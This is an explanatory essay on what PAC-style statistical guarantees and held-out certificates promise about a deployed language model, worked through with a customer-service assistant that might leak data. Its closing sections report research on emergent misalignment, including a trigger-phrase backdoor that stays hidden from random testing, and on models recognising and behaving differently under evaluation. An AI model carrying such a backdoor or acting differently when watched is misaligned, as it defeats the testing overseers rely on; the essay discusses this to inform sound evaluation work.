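# What PAC-style guarantees promise about a deployed model

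## What does a PAC guarantee say?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for studying machine learning. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. It addresses the problem of predicting how a model will do on new cases from how it does on a limited sample. Under a PAC guarantee, with high probability over the random draw of the sample (the "probably"), the model's average error on new cases from the same source stays below a stated number (the "approximately correct").

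*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with an example about papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The island's papayas occur in certain proportions, perhaps many soft orange ones and few hard green ones, and a probability distribution is the complete table of those proportions. The newcomer never sees this table and has only a sample, the papayas she has picked and tasted. If each papaya is drawn from the same distribution regardless of what she picked before, the draws are independent, and a large sample will tend to resemble the island's papayas as a whole.

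For example, a company might run a customer-service assistant, a language model with access to account records, and worry that it will leak one customer's data to another. The inputs are the conversations that customers bring to the assistant, and the deployment distribution, D, is the probability distribution they come from. The loss is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scores how bad the model's output is on one input. Here it is 1 if the assistant leaks another customer's data and 0 otherwise. The population risk is the average loss over D. Because the loss here is always 0 or 1, the population risk is the probability of a leak in a random conversation from D, also called the failure rate.

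Nobody can compute the population risk, because D is unknown. The company can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the sample it has collected. It draws 3,000 conversations at random, checks each one, and finds no leak, so the empirical risk is zero. PAC guarantees describe how far the population risk can be from the empirical risk.

### Valiant's definition and the agnostic version

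In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) asked when a machine can learn a program for recognising a concept without anyone writing it. His concepts were yes-or-no rules over true-or-false variables. The learner could request random positive examples, and it could query an oracle to find out whether a case of its choosing was positive.

Valiant called a class of programs learnable if some algorithm met two conditions. First, it had to run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Second, for every program in the class and every distribution over that program's positive examples, it had to produce a close imitation with high probability. The imitation could never answer yes when the original program answered no, and it could miss only a small fraction of the positive examples, weighted by how often they occur. A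 single adjustable number set both the required probability and the allowed fraction. If that number is 100, the algorithm must have at least a 99% chance of producing an imitation that misses at most 1% of the positive examples. Valiant remarked that two separate numbers would be more precise, and later writers use an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ.

The modern textbook definition, as *Understanding Machine Learning* has it, leaves out the running time and allows errors in both directions. Read aloud in order, it goes like this. There is an algorithm, and there is a rule that assigns a sample size to each pair of ε and δ, such that:

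- for every ε and every δ,
- for every distribution D over inputs,
- for every way of labelling the inputs that some model in the class gets entirely right,
- with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that many independent examples,
- the algorithm returns a model whose population risk is at most ε.

The order of the terms in the guarantee matters. The algorithm and sample size come before the distribution, so the same choice of both must work for every possible distribution. The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" comes after the distribution, when only the draw of examples is left to chance. The model comes last because it depends on those examples. People often confuse the two probabilities in the guarantee. The risk is the probability that the finished model errs on a random input. The δ bounds the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the algorithm returns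 a bad model.

The third line is a strong assumption because it requires the class to contain a perfect model. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie dropped it in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), building on a 1992 framework by David Haussler. They chose the word "agnostic", whose root means "not known", because the designer no longer assumes that nature follows a simple rule. It may then be impossible for any model in the class to achieve a small risk, so the agnostic definition replaces the last line with a comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a model whose population risk is at most ε above that of the best model in the class. If the best model errs on 29% of inputs, then one that errs on 30% satisfies the definition at ε = 0.01.

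### Learnability theorems and certificates

Both definitions describe algorithms. In *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, Sutherland (2025) explicitly defines agnostic PAC learning as something an algorithm does to a class of models, and notes that the matching bounds depend on the class, the loss and the sample size, but not on D. Such a result is a learnability theorem. It helps someone decide how to learn or how much data to collect, but the company cannot use it to find its assistant's leak rate.

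Learnability theorems also need a restricted class of models. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves this with a "no free lunch" theorem. For any learning algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions and gets fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which it can fail badly. On that distribution, the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule that errs on at least an eighth of inputs, even though some other rule makes no errors.

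A certificate is an upper bound on the risk of one model, computed from one sample. Like the theorem, it holds for every distribution, provided that the sample came from that distribution, but unlike the theorem, it does not guarantee in advance that the bound will be small. If the assistant leaks in a tenth of conversations, a valid certificate will, with high probability over the draw of the sample, give a bound of a tenth or more. People call both kinds of result PAC guarantees, but the certificate is the one that matters for a model already in use.

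### No leaks in 3,000 conversations

The simplest certificate needs only multiplication. Let p be the assistant's true failure rate. A random conversation passes the check with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and n conversations all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

An assistant that leaks once in 10,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a leak. At one leak in 1,000 the chance is just under 5%, and at one in 500 it is about 0.25%. For a leak rate p, the chance is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.000998. Any assistant with a higher rate would show at least one leak in more than 95% of such samples. The company can therefore certify, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In the notation of the definition, ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05.

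A simple formula gives a bound for other sample sizes. Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the chance of a clean sample of size n is at most e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives a bound on p of log(1/δ)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

This calculation does not depend on the model's size, architecture or training method, so a short lookup table and a model with a trillion parameters get the same certificate from the same clean sample. The certificate is valid only if the 3,000 conversations played no part in training or choosing the assistant. A certificate that meets this condition is called a held-out bound.

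### When the data helped to choose the model

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show how badly a rule can generalize without that condition. Their rule stores the label of every papaya in the sample and labels every other papaya "not tasty". Its empirical risk is zero on any sample, but in their example, where half of all papayas are tasty, its population risk is one half.

The same thing happens less visibly with the assistant. Suppose the company writes 1,000 candidate system prompts (the standing instructions placed before each conversation), runs all of them on the same 3,000 conversations, and deploys one that never leaked. Suppose also that every candidate actually leaks once in 500 conversations. Each has only a 0.25% chance of a clean record, but on average between two and three of the 1,000 will have one. The company deploys one of those and computes 0.1%, which is half the true leak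 rate.

The repair uses the union bound, a basic fact about probability: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. It holds even if the events are entangled, as they are when every candidate faces the same conversations. Say that a candidate misleads the company if its failure rate is above ε and its record is still clean. Each candidate misleads with probability at most e^(−εm), where m is the number of conversations. With |H| candidates in the class H, the chance that any of them misleads is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ gives

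ε = (log |H| + log 1/δ) / m.

With 3,000 conversations, the bound is about 0.33% for 1,000 candidate prompts and about 0.56% for a million. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so even a very wide search can leave a usable bound.

Two changes turn this into the general result. The first extends it to losses other than 0 and 1 and to samples that contain some failures. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that the population risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²/Δ²), where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities.

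The other change concerns how to divide δ. The union bound over 1,000 prompts gave each candidate the same allowance, δ/1000, for being misleading. Nothing requires equal shares. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) gives model h the share P(h)·δ, where P is a prior, a set of weights that add up to at most 1. The shares then add up to at most δ, and the union bound goes through exactly as before, even for an infinite list of models. Setting exp(−2mε²/Δ²) equal to P(h)·δ and solving for ε yields the bound that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, take as their starting point. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h at once,

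population risk ≤ empirical risk + Δ · √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m ).

Because the guarantee holds for every model at once, it holds for whichever one training produces. This type of guarantee, computed from the training data with a penalty for the model's complexity, is called a generalization bound. The one hard requirement is that someone fixes P, the weighting over models, before seeing the data. Otherwise they could put all the weight on the trained model afterwards and avoid the penalty.

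Because the formula is general, its bound is looser than necessary when no leaks have been observed. For one assistant chosen in advance, with P(h) = 1 and no leaks in 3,000 conversations, the formula gives a bound of 2.2%, against 0.1% from direct multiplication. The formula relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that a rare event varies little from sample to sample. The 2013 tutorial uses a tighter inequality that does, which gives about 0.2% in the same case.

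### Why a short description earns a smaller penalty

The formula doesn't specify where the weights come from. One convenient choice is to base them on the length of each model's description. Each model is written as a string of bits in a fixed code, where no model's string is the beginning of another's. If a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the results start with a given k-bit string with probability 2^(−k). At most one model's string can match the tosses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as the prior. The term log 1/P(h) then becomes k·log 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

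The reason is that there are more possible descriptions at longer lengths, so each gets a smaller share of δ. There are only 1,024 strings of ten bits, and each can have a fair-sized share. There are more strings of 1,600 bits than anyone could list, so each share is tiny, and a model with a description that long needs far more evidence before a good record supports a tight bound. In the running example, picking from a list of 1,000 prompts takes about ten bits, and the clean-record version of the bound stays near 0.33%. If the company lets an optimiser write any 20-character prompt, at eight bits a character, the bound rises to 3.8%. For any 200-character prompt, it is 37%.

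Theorists call results like this Occam bounds, after Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler explanation. *Understanding Machine Learning* cautions that no model generalises better merely because its description is short. The code is arbitrary, and could give a sprawling model a string of three bits and a neat one a string of 100,000. A short description earns a small penalty only because the code was chosen before seeing the data. Choosing a code in advance is a weaker commitment than naming a single model to test, but it covers many models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, adds that the prior need not be true, or even be one that the training process used. The bound is still valid if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

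Wilson also describes how to apply the formula to a neural network, which can be trained by any method. Its training loss and the size of its stored file go into the formula. A model with a billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bits, and with fewer than about 5.5 billion independent examples, the penalty exceeds the full range of the loss. Lotfi and colleagues count whole documents as examples because the words within a document depend on one another. Their training corpus holds about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too few to make up 5.5 billion documents. Bounds for real language models therefore depend on extreme compression.

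A bound that fails this way is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no better than what random guessing would achieve. For next-token prediction, Lotfi and colleagues set the threshold at an error rate of 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the threshold is 99.998%, so even a proof that a model picks the wrong next token at most 99% of the time would count as non-vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes "non-vacuous" in stronger terms, as "non-trivial, offering actual predictive power".

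## What does "95% confidence" mean for a model that already exists?

The confidence parameter δ is a probability over the samples that the company might have drawn. Before the company collects its 3,000 conversations, an assistant with a failure rate above 0.1% has less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. Once the conversations have been collected, nothing random remains. The assistant has a definite failure rate, perhaps 0.02% or 0.3%, so the claim that the rate is at most 0.1% is either true or false. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) presents its bounds as confidence intervals in which only the draw of the data is random.

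The statistician Jerzy Neyman developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. A 95% confidence procedure computes a range from each sample, and in 95% of repeated samples the range contains the true value. Neyman asked whether, once a particular range has been computed, it contains the true value with 95% probability. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call the belief that it does the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are prevalent in every population studied, including people with long experience.

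A deliberately useless certificate illustrates the fallacy. Suppose the company rolls a twenty-sided die instead of testing its assistant. On a 1 it certifies that the assistant never leaks, and on any other number it certifies that the leak rate is at most 100%. The certified bound is true at least 95% of the time, however often the assistant leaks. But after a roll of 1, nobody should assign 95% probability to the claim that the assistant never leaks. Morey and colleagues use a similar example, a procedure whose interval contains either every number or none.

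The 5% is a ceiling on how often the procedure issues a false certificate. The actual frequency depends on the model. Langford points out that for a model with a large enough error rate, the bound fails almost exactly a δ portion of the time. It never fails for an assistant that never leaks. The 5% is therefore neither the probability that the assistant is unsafe nor the chance that a customer's next conversation leaks. For a random conversation, the chance of a leak is at most 0.1% if the certificate is true and higher if it is false.

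### Fifty false certificates out of sixty

The probability that a certified model is bad can be much higher than δ. Suppose the company tests 1,000 candidate models, each on its own 3,000 random conversations. Of these models, 990 leak in just over 0.1% of conversations and ten never leak. Each of the 990 has about a 5% chance of showing no leaks in its test, so about 50 of them pass. All ten good models pass too. The company then has roughly 60 models with a certificate of "at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence", and about 50 of those certificates are false.

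The guarantee still holds because the same procedure also gives bounds for the 940 models that leaked during testing, and all of those bounds are true. The bound is about 0.16% for a model with one leak in 3,000 conversations and higher for a model with more leaks. Over all 1,000 runs, about 5% of the bounds are false, as expected. But the false bounds all belong to models with clean records, which are the models the company wants to deploy.

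The result depends on the mix of candidates. If the 990 bad models leaked in one conversation out of 100, each would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing, and the company could expect all of its certified models to be good. A clean record looks the same in both cases, and the company can't learn the proportion of candidates at each failure rate from 3,000 tests of a single model.

### What a Bayesian reading adds

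Arthur Bowley raised this objection when Neyman first presented his theory. As Morey and colleagues recount, he wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Someone with a confidence interval knows that either the true value lies inside it or something improbable has happened. Bowley argued that weighing these two possibilities requires a judgement of how likely the various values were beforehand, which the theory was supposed to do without.

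Bayesian statistics supplies that judgement as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before testing. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance that a model with that failure rate would produce the observed record, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the company picks one of the 1,000 candidates at random, its prior is 99% on "just above 0.1%" and 1% on "never". After a clean record, the probability that the model is bad is

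0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 83%.

This is the number people usually want from a certificate, but it is only as reliable as the prior. Here the prior came from the known mix of candidates, which a real company would not have. One neutral-looking substitute treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 3,000 clean conversations, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is at most 0.1%, which matches the certificate almost exactly. But the same prior implies that, before testing, there was a 50% chance that the assistant would leak in more than half of all conversations, and a company that doesn't believe this has no reason to accept the 95%.

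A Bayesian prior is a belief about the world, and when that belief is wrong, the conclusion can be wrong too. The "prior" in the generalization bounds only divides δ among models and cannot make a bound invalid, which is why Langford puts the word in quotation marks.

### Passing every test and then failing

There is one statement about the next conversation that needs no prior at all. For a model with failure rate p, the chance of passing n tests and then failing on the next use is

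p(1 − p)^n.

This product is largest at an intermediate failure rate, because a very bad model almost never passes the tests and a very good one almost never fails afterwards. The maximum is at p = 1/(n + 1), where the product is about 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. For 3,000 tests, the model most likely to pass and then leak in the next conversation is one that leaks about once in 3,000 conversations. It has a 37% chance of passing and about a 0.012% chance of doing both.

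This bound is useful for judging a policy in advance. Suppose the company decides to test one assistant and deploy it only if the record is clean. Whatever the assistant's failure rate, the expected number of leaks in the first million conversations is at most about 123, counting zero leaks if the company doesn't deploy it.

The 0.012% is a joint probability, the chance that a model passes all 3,000 tests and then leaks in the next conversation. A company that has seen a clean record needs the conditional probability, the chance of a leak given that the model passed, which can be much higher. For example, an assistant that leaks in half of all conversations has practically no chance of passing 3,000 tests, so its joint probability is practically zero too. If it did pass by luck, it would still leak in the next conversation with probability one half, because passing a test does not improve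 the model. The gap also appears in less extreme cases. Among the roughly 60 certified models above, the average chance of a leak in the next conversation is about 0.083%, nearly seven times the joint bound.

To get from the joint probability to the conditional one, the company has to divide by the chance of passing, and that brings the prior back. It need not be a complete prior, though. Engineers who assess safety-critical software use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation fills in the rest in the least favourable way. Suppose the assessor's only belief is a probability θ that the assistant never leaks. In the worst case, all the remaining probability sits on a single failure rate p, and the chance of a leak in the next conversation, given a clean record, is

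(1 − θ)·p(1 − p)^n / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n).

If θ is one half and the model has passed 3,000 clean tests, this never exceeds 0.01%, whatever p is. If θ is 1%, it can reach about 0.09%.

The assessor can also state how much probability falls in each of several ranges of failure rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that, for a clean record, the least favourable prior puts the failure rates at the bottom of their ranges. Bad models with the lowest failure rates are the most likely to pass, which is also why the bad models in the base-rate example had failure rates just above 0.1%.

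The beliefs still need support. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions experience with earlier, similar systems as one source. It also describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. This keeps exposure small until safe driving has built up the evidence. A failure rate of exactly zero is harder to believe for a language model that generates words by random sampling, since almost any output has some probability. A belief that the rate is below one in a billion would work nearly as well in the calculation, but it would still need to be justified.

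### Conformal prediction

The difference between joint and conditional probability also matters for conformal prediction, a widely used method that turns a model's single guess into a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) studies the version that most later authors call split conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers that were not used in training.

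Suppose the customer-service assistant also predicts how many days a refund will take, and the company wants a margin of error that is right 90% of the time. The company takes 1,000 past refunds as its calibration set and sorts the prediction errors, in days, from smallest to largest. It then picks the 901st error, because 90% of 1,001 rounds up to 901. If that error is three days, the company reports every new prediction as "plus or minus three days".

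If the new refund comes from the same source as the other 1,000, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the 901 smallest is therefore just over 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model gets a wider margin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call this property marginal coverage in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

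Marginal coverage is an average over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new refund. The company, however, calibrates once and may go on using the same three days for years. What matters to it is the share of future refunds that fall within that particular margin, and this share depends on which 1,000 refunds it happened to draw. Vovk worked out how it varies. If no two errors are exactly equal, the share follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With n calibration cases and a target error rate α, it is

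Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is α(n + 1) rounded down.

For the refunds, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts about 96% of the distribution between 88% and 92%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes because of this narrow spread. About 48% of calibration sets still give a margin that covers less than 90% of future refunds. With 20 calibration cases, the marginal guarantee is still 90%, but about one calibration set in 14 gives coverage below 80%.

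The outcome can be much worse in full conformal prediction, which does not set aside a calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which marginal coverage holds at 90%, but for nearly one in ten training datasets, the resulting prediction sets almost never contain the right answer. A company that trained on one of those datasets would have a useless predictor.

For the split method, Vovk gives a guarantee in PAC form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the finished predictor errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. This requires a slightly wider margin. In the refund example, the company can be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage if it uses the 916th smallest error instead of the 901st. Vovk notes that the guarantee closely resembles Langford's held-out bound. Langford bounds the error rate of a finished model, while Vovk starts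 from a tolerable error rate and finds a margin that achieves it. The PAC guarantee also requires independent draws, whereas marginal coverage requires only that the cases were equally likely to arrive in any order.

### Confidence is cheap and accuracy is expensive

A tester can set δ far below 5% without a proportional increase in testing. The number of clean tests needed for a certificate is about log(1/δ)/ε, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At ε = 0.1%, a δ of 5% takes about 3,000 tests and a δ of one in a million takes about 13,800, or 4.6 times as many. The growth is slow because a model that leaks in 0.1% of conversations has only a 5% chance of passing each batch of 3,000 tests, so its chance of passing two batches is 0.25%, and each further batch reduces that chance by the same factor.

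Improving accuracy takes far more tests than raising confidence. To lower ε from 0.1% to 0.01% at the same confidence, the company needs ten times as many tests, or about 30,000. If it uses Hoeffding's inequality, as the general bound for losses other than 0 and 1 does, it needs a hundred times as many tests to make the margin above the empirical risk ten times smaller.

The company can also raise its confidence without new tests by accepting a weaker bound. Its 3,000 clean conversations support a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, or at most 0.46% at 99.9999% confidence (a δ of one in a million).

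A tiny δ can give a false sense of security because it covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. The whole guarantee depends on the draws being independent, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. When δ is one in a million, a mistake in collecting the sample is a much more likely reason for the certificate to be wrong.

### Many models, many certificates

Being able to raise confidence with little extra data is especially useful when there is more than one certificate. If the company issues 20 certificates at 95% confidence, each for a different model on a fresh sample, it should expect up to one of them to be false, and the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, it can give each a δ of 5%/20, or 0.25%. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is false is then at most 5%. With 3,000 clean conversations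 per model, this raises each bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, requires the same correction as choosing among system prompts. If the company tests 50 checkpoints on the same 3,000 conversations, it divides δ by 50, and the bound for a checkpoint with no failures becomes 0.23%. It could instead choose a checkpoint using 1,500 of the conversations and test only that one on the other 1,500. If there are no failures in the second half either, the held-out bound is 0.2%, with no correction needed.

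Langford proves that the correction is sometimes unavoidable. He constructs a problem in which the classifiers' errors are independent and the classifier with the fewest training errors violates its corrected bound with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 5%. If all the candidates were the same model, no correction would be necessary. Checkpoints from a single training run probably fall between these two cases, so dividing δ by 50 is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

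Retesting is easier to overlook. A company that retrains after every failed test and tries again on new data is also issuing many certificates, even if it publishes only the last. If retraining never helps and every version leaks in 0.1% of conversations, the company will still get a clean test after about 20 attempts on average. To account for this without knowing the number of attempts in advance, it can give the first attempt half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds δ. The fifth attempt then needs about 6,500 clean conversations to support a bound of 0.1%.

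The correction would also have helped the company with 1,000 candidates. With a δ of 5%/1,000 for each model, it would have needed about 9,900 clean conversations per candidate instead of 3,000. The ten good models would still have passed, and the chance that any of the 990 bad models passed would have been about 5%.

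## Which inputs is the probability taken over?

Every bound so far has assumed that the 3,000 test conversations and the assistant's later conversations come from the same distribution, D. For the papayas, D was a table of colours and softness. For a language model, D must also describe how the company has set up the model, because the setup can change the output for the same customer question.

### What has to stay fixed

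A certificate for the customer-service assistant depends on:

- the prompts, meaning what customers write about, in which languages, and how often each kind of request arrives;
- the system prompt;
- the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token from its own probabilities;
- the tools, such as the account database, and what they return;
- the model version.

Strictly, D is a distribution over inputs, and the decoding settings and model version determine what the assistant does with each input. A certificate holds only if both the input distribution and this behaviour stay fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) therefore uses one joint distribution over prompts and responses. Its guarantee for a monitoring model no longer holds if the monitored model's weights, decoding settings, system prompt or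 prompts change.

Small changes to decoding settings can affect how often a model gives harmful responses. Temperature, a common decoding setting, controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt from one model at two temperatures. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If a company tests a model at one temperature and deploys it at another, the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

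An outside provider can update the model behind an unchanged name without the company noticing. OLMo 3.1, an open model, has the same base model and training data as OLMo 3 and differs only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* cites a finding by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that OLMo 3.1 mentions being tested nearly twice as often in its reasoning as OLMo 3 does.

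### Hostile prompts can belong to D

Independent sampling restricts how the test conversations relate to each other and to later ones, but not what they contain. D can include insults, attempts at fraud and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), as long as they are as common in use as they were in the test. One of the datasets Lamb and colleagues certify on consists entirely of jailbreak attempts.

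Suppose that 1% of the company's conversations are attempts to trick the assistant into revealing someone else's data. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 of them. If none of the 3,000 leaks data, the bound of 0.1% holds for the whole mixture. For the hostile conversations alone, 30 tests without a leak support a bound of only about 9.5%. The 0.1% bound also depends on the hostile share staying at 1%. An attacker who finds a prompt that works will repeat it and share it, and after that the conversations no longer come from the D that the company tested.

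### Tokens, replies, conversations and episodes

To calculate a failure rate, the company has to choose what to count. It could count tokens, replies, whole conversations, or episodes, which are complete runs of an agent (a model that carries out a task through many actions). This choice can change the failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

An agent that works in episodes of 200 steps and fails on 0.1% of steps could have at least one failure in anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of its episodes, depending on how the failures are distributed. The union bound gives the upper limit of 200 × 0.1%, or 20%, which the agent reaches if no episode contains more than one failure. If steps fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in an episode is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If each episode fails at either every step or none, the chance is only 0.1%.

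The unit also determines how much evidence a sample contains. Fifteen episodes of 200 steps make up 3,000 steps, but the steps within an episode are not independent draws because they share a task, a user and a history. If the company treated them as 3,000 independent tests, a clean record would seem to support a bound of 0.1% per step. The company has only 15 independent episodes, which support a bound of about 18% per episode. Certifying 0.1% per episode would take about 3,000 clean episodes, or 600,000 steps. Because tokens within a text are also dependent, Lotfi and colleagues counted documents, and later bounds that count tokens apply only to contexts like those in the training data.

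Even with independent draws, sampling replies gives more weight to long conversations than sampling conversations does. Suppose 99% of conversations contain two replies and 1% contain 200. About half of all replies then come from the longest 1% of conversations. If leaks happen mostly in long conversations, the company will find far more of them by sampling replies than by sampling the same number of conversations, but the resulting rate is not the probability that a conversation leaks. The certificate should be based on whichever unit, replies or conversations, the company wants to make a promise about.

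### One prompt or many

A language model picks its tokens at random, so it has a probability of failure even on a single fixed prompt. Nazeri and colleagues bound this probability. They contrast their work with earlier studies that estimate failure rates by drawing prompts from a dataset, where the randomness comes mainly from the choice of prompt.

If the company runs a single prompt 3,000 times without a leak, it can be 95% confident that this prompt causes a leak at most 0.1% of the time. The test guarantees nothing about a prompt that differs by one word. If the company instead runs 3,000 randomly drawn prompts once each without a leak, the 0.1% limit applies to the average leak rate over prompts. That average could come from a tiny risk on every prompt or from certain failure on one prompt in a thousand.

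Testers often run each prompt several times, for example 100 prompts 30 times each. The 3,000 outputs should not go into the formula as 3,000 samples, because repeating a prompt only improves the estimate for that prompt, and the company needs new prompts to learn more about D. Suppose the assistant always leaks on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. A random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing every bad one, in which case all 3,000 outputs are clean. If the company put 3,000 into the formula, it would then certify a leak rate of at most 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. With 3,000 separate prompts, the chance of missing every bad one is less than one in a trillion.

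### When the inputs change

If the inputs come from a new distribution D′ but the model and its settings stay the same, two inequalities limit how much the failure rate can change.

The distance bound uses the total variation distance between D and D′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1,

risk under D′ ≤ risk under D + total variation distance.

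Changing D into D′ moves probability from some inputs to others, and the distance is the total amount moved. In the worst case, the model never fails on the inputs that lost probability and always fails on those that gained it.

The ratio bound applies if no input is more than k times as likely under D′ as it was under D. Each input's contribution to the failure rate then grows at most k-fold, so

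risk under D′ ≤ k × risk under D.

Suppose the share of hostile conversations rises from 1% to 5%, while the mix within the hostile and ordinary groups stays the same. Four percentage points of probability have moved, so the distance bound raises the certified 0.1% to 4.1%. Hostile conversations are five times as likely as before, so the ratio bound gives 0.5%. The leak rate could actually be that high. If every leak happens in a hostile conversation, an overall rate of 0.1% before the shift means that 10% of hostile conversations leak. After the shift, hostile conversations make up 5% of the total, and 10% of 5% is 0.5%.

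The ratio bound is useless for inputs that could not have appeared in the test. If the company expands abroad and 4% of its conversations are now in a language that no customer used before, no finite k works. Only the distance bound still applies, and it gives 4.1%. Both bounds also depend on the size of the change, which the company can't measure from the old sample.

### Equal scores on D, different behaviour elsewhere

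These inequalities describe the worst case. A real model's behaviour on changed inputs depends on what it has learned, which good performance on D does not fully determine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways.

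In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracies varied much more on artificially corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. The researchers found similar effects in medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk.

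Models with the same score on the same test get the same held-out bound, even if some will do worse than others when the inputs change. The bound is still correct, because it covers only inputs drawn from D, but a company that expects its customers to change cannot use it to choose between these models.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Neither inequality applies if the model itself changes, because its behaviour can then differ on every input even if the inputs stay the same. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, show how large that difference can be.

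Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. On a broader set of questions the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, so the same model's measured failure rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. The misalignment disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

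In the variant most relevant to a tester, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time when the phrase was absent, but when it was present, the model gave them more often than the model trained without a trigger. If the phrase never occurs in D, a certificate of 0.1% can be correct for such a model, and more tests from D will not reveal the problem.

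Later work produced the effect with other training data and in smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also found the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. In GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o, the rate was about 50%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2026 *Nature* paper. The misalignment seems easy to undo once someone knows about it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored normal behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples.

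These researchers all chose flawed or harmful training data, so their rates can't be used to estimate what happens when a company fine-tunes its assistant on refund policies. But the company can't assume the old certificate still holds just because the new training covered only refunds. It needs a fresh sample of outputs from the fine-tuned model.

### Models that recognise tests

In many safety tests, researchers write the prompts themselves, often to provoke a rare behaviour, rather than randomly sampling real conversations. A model may then recognise that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

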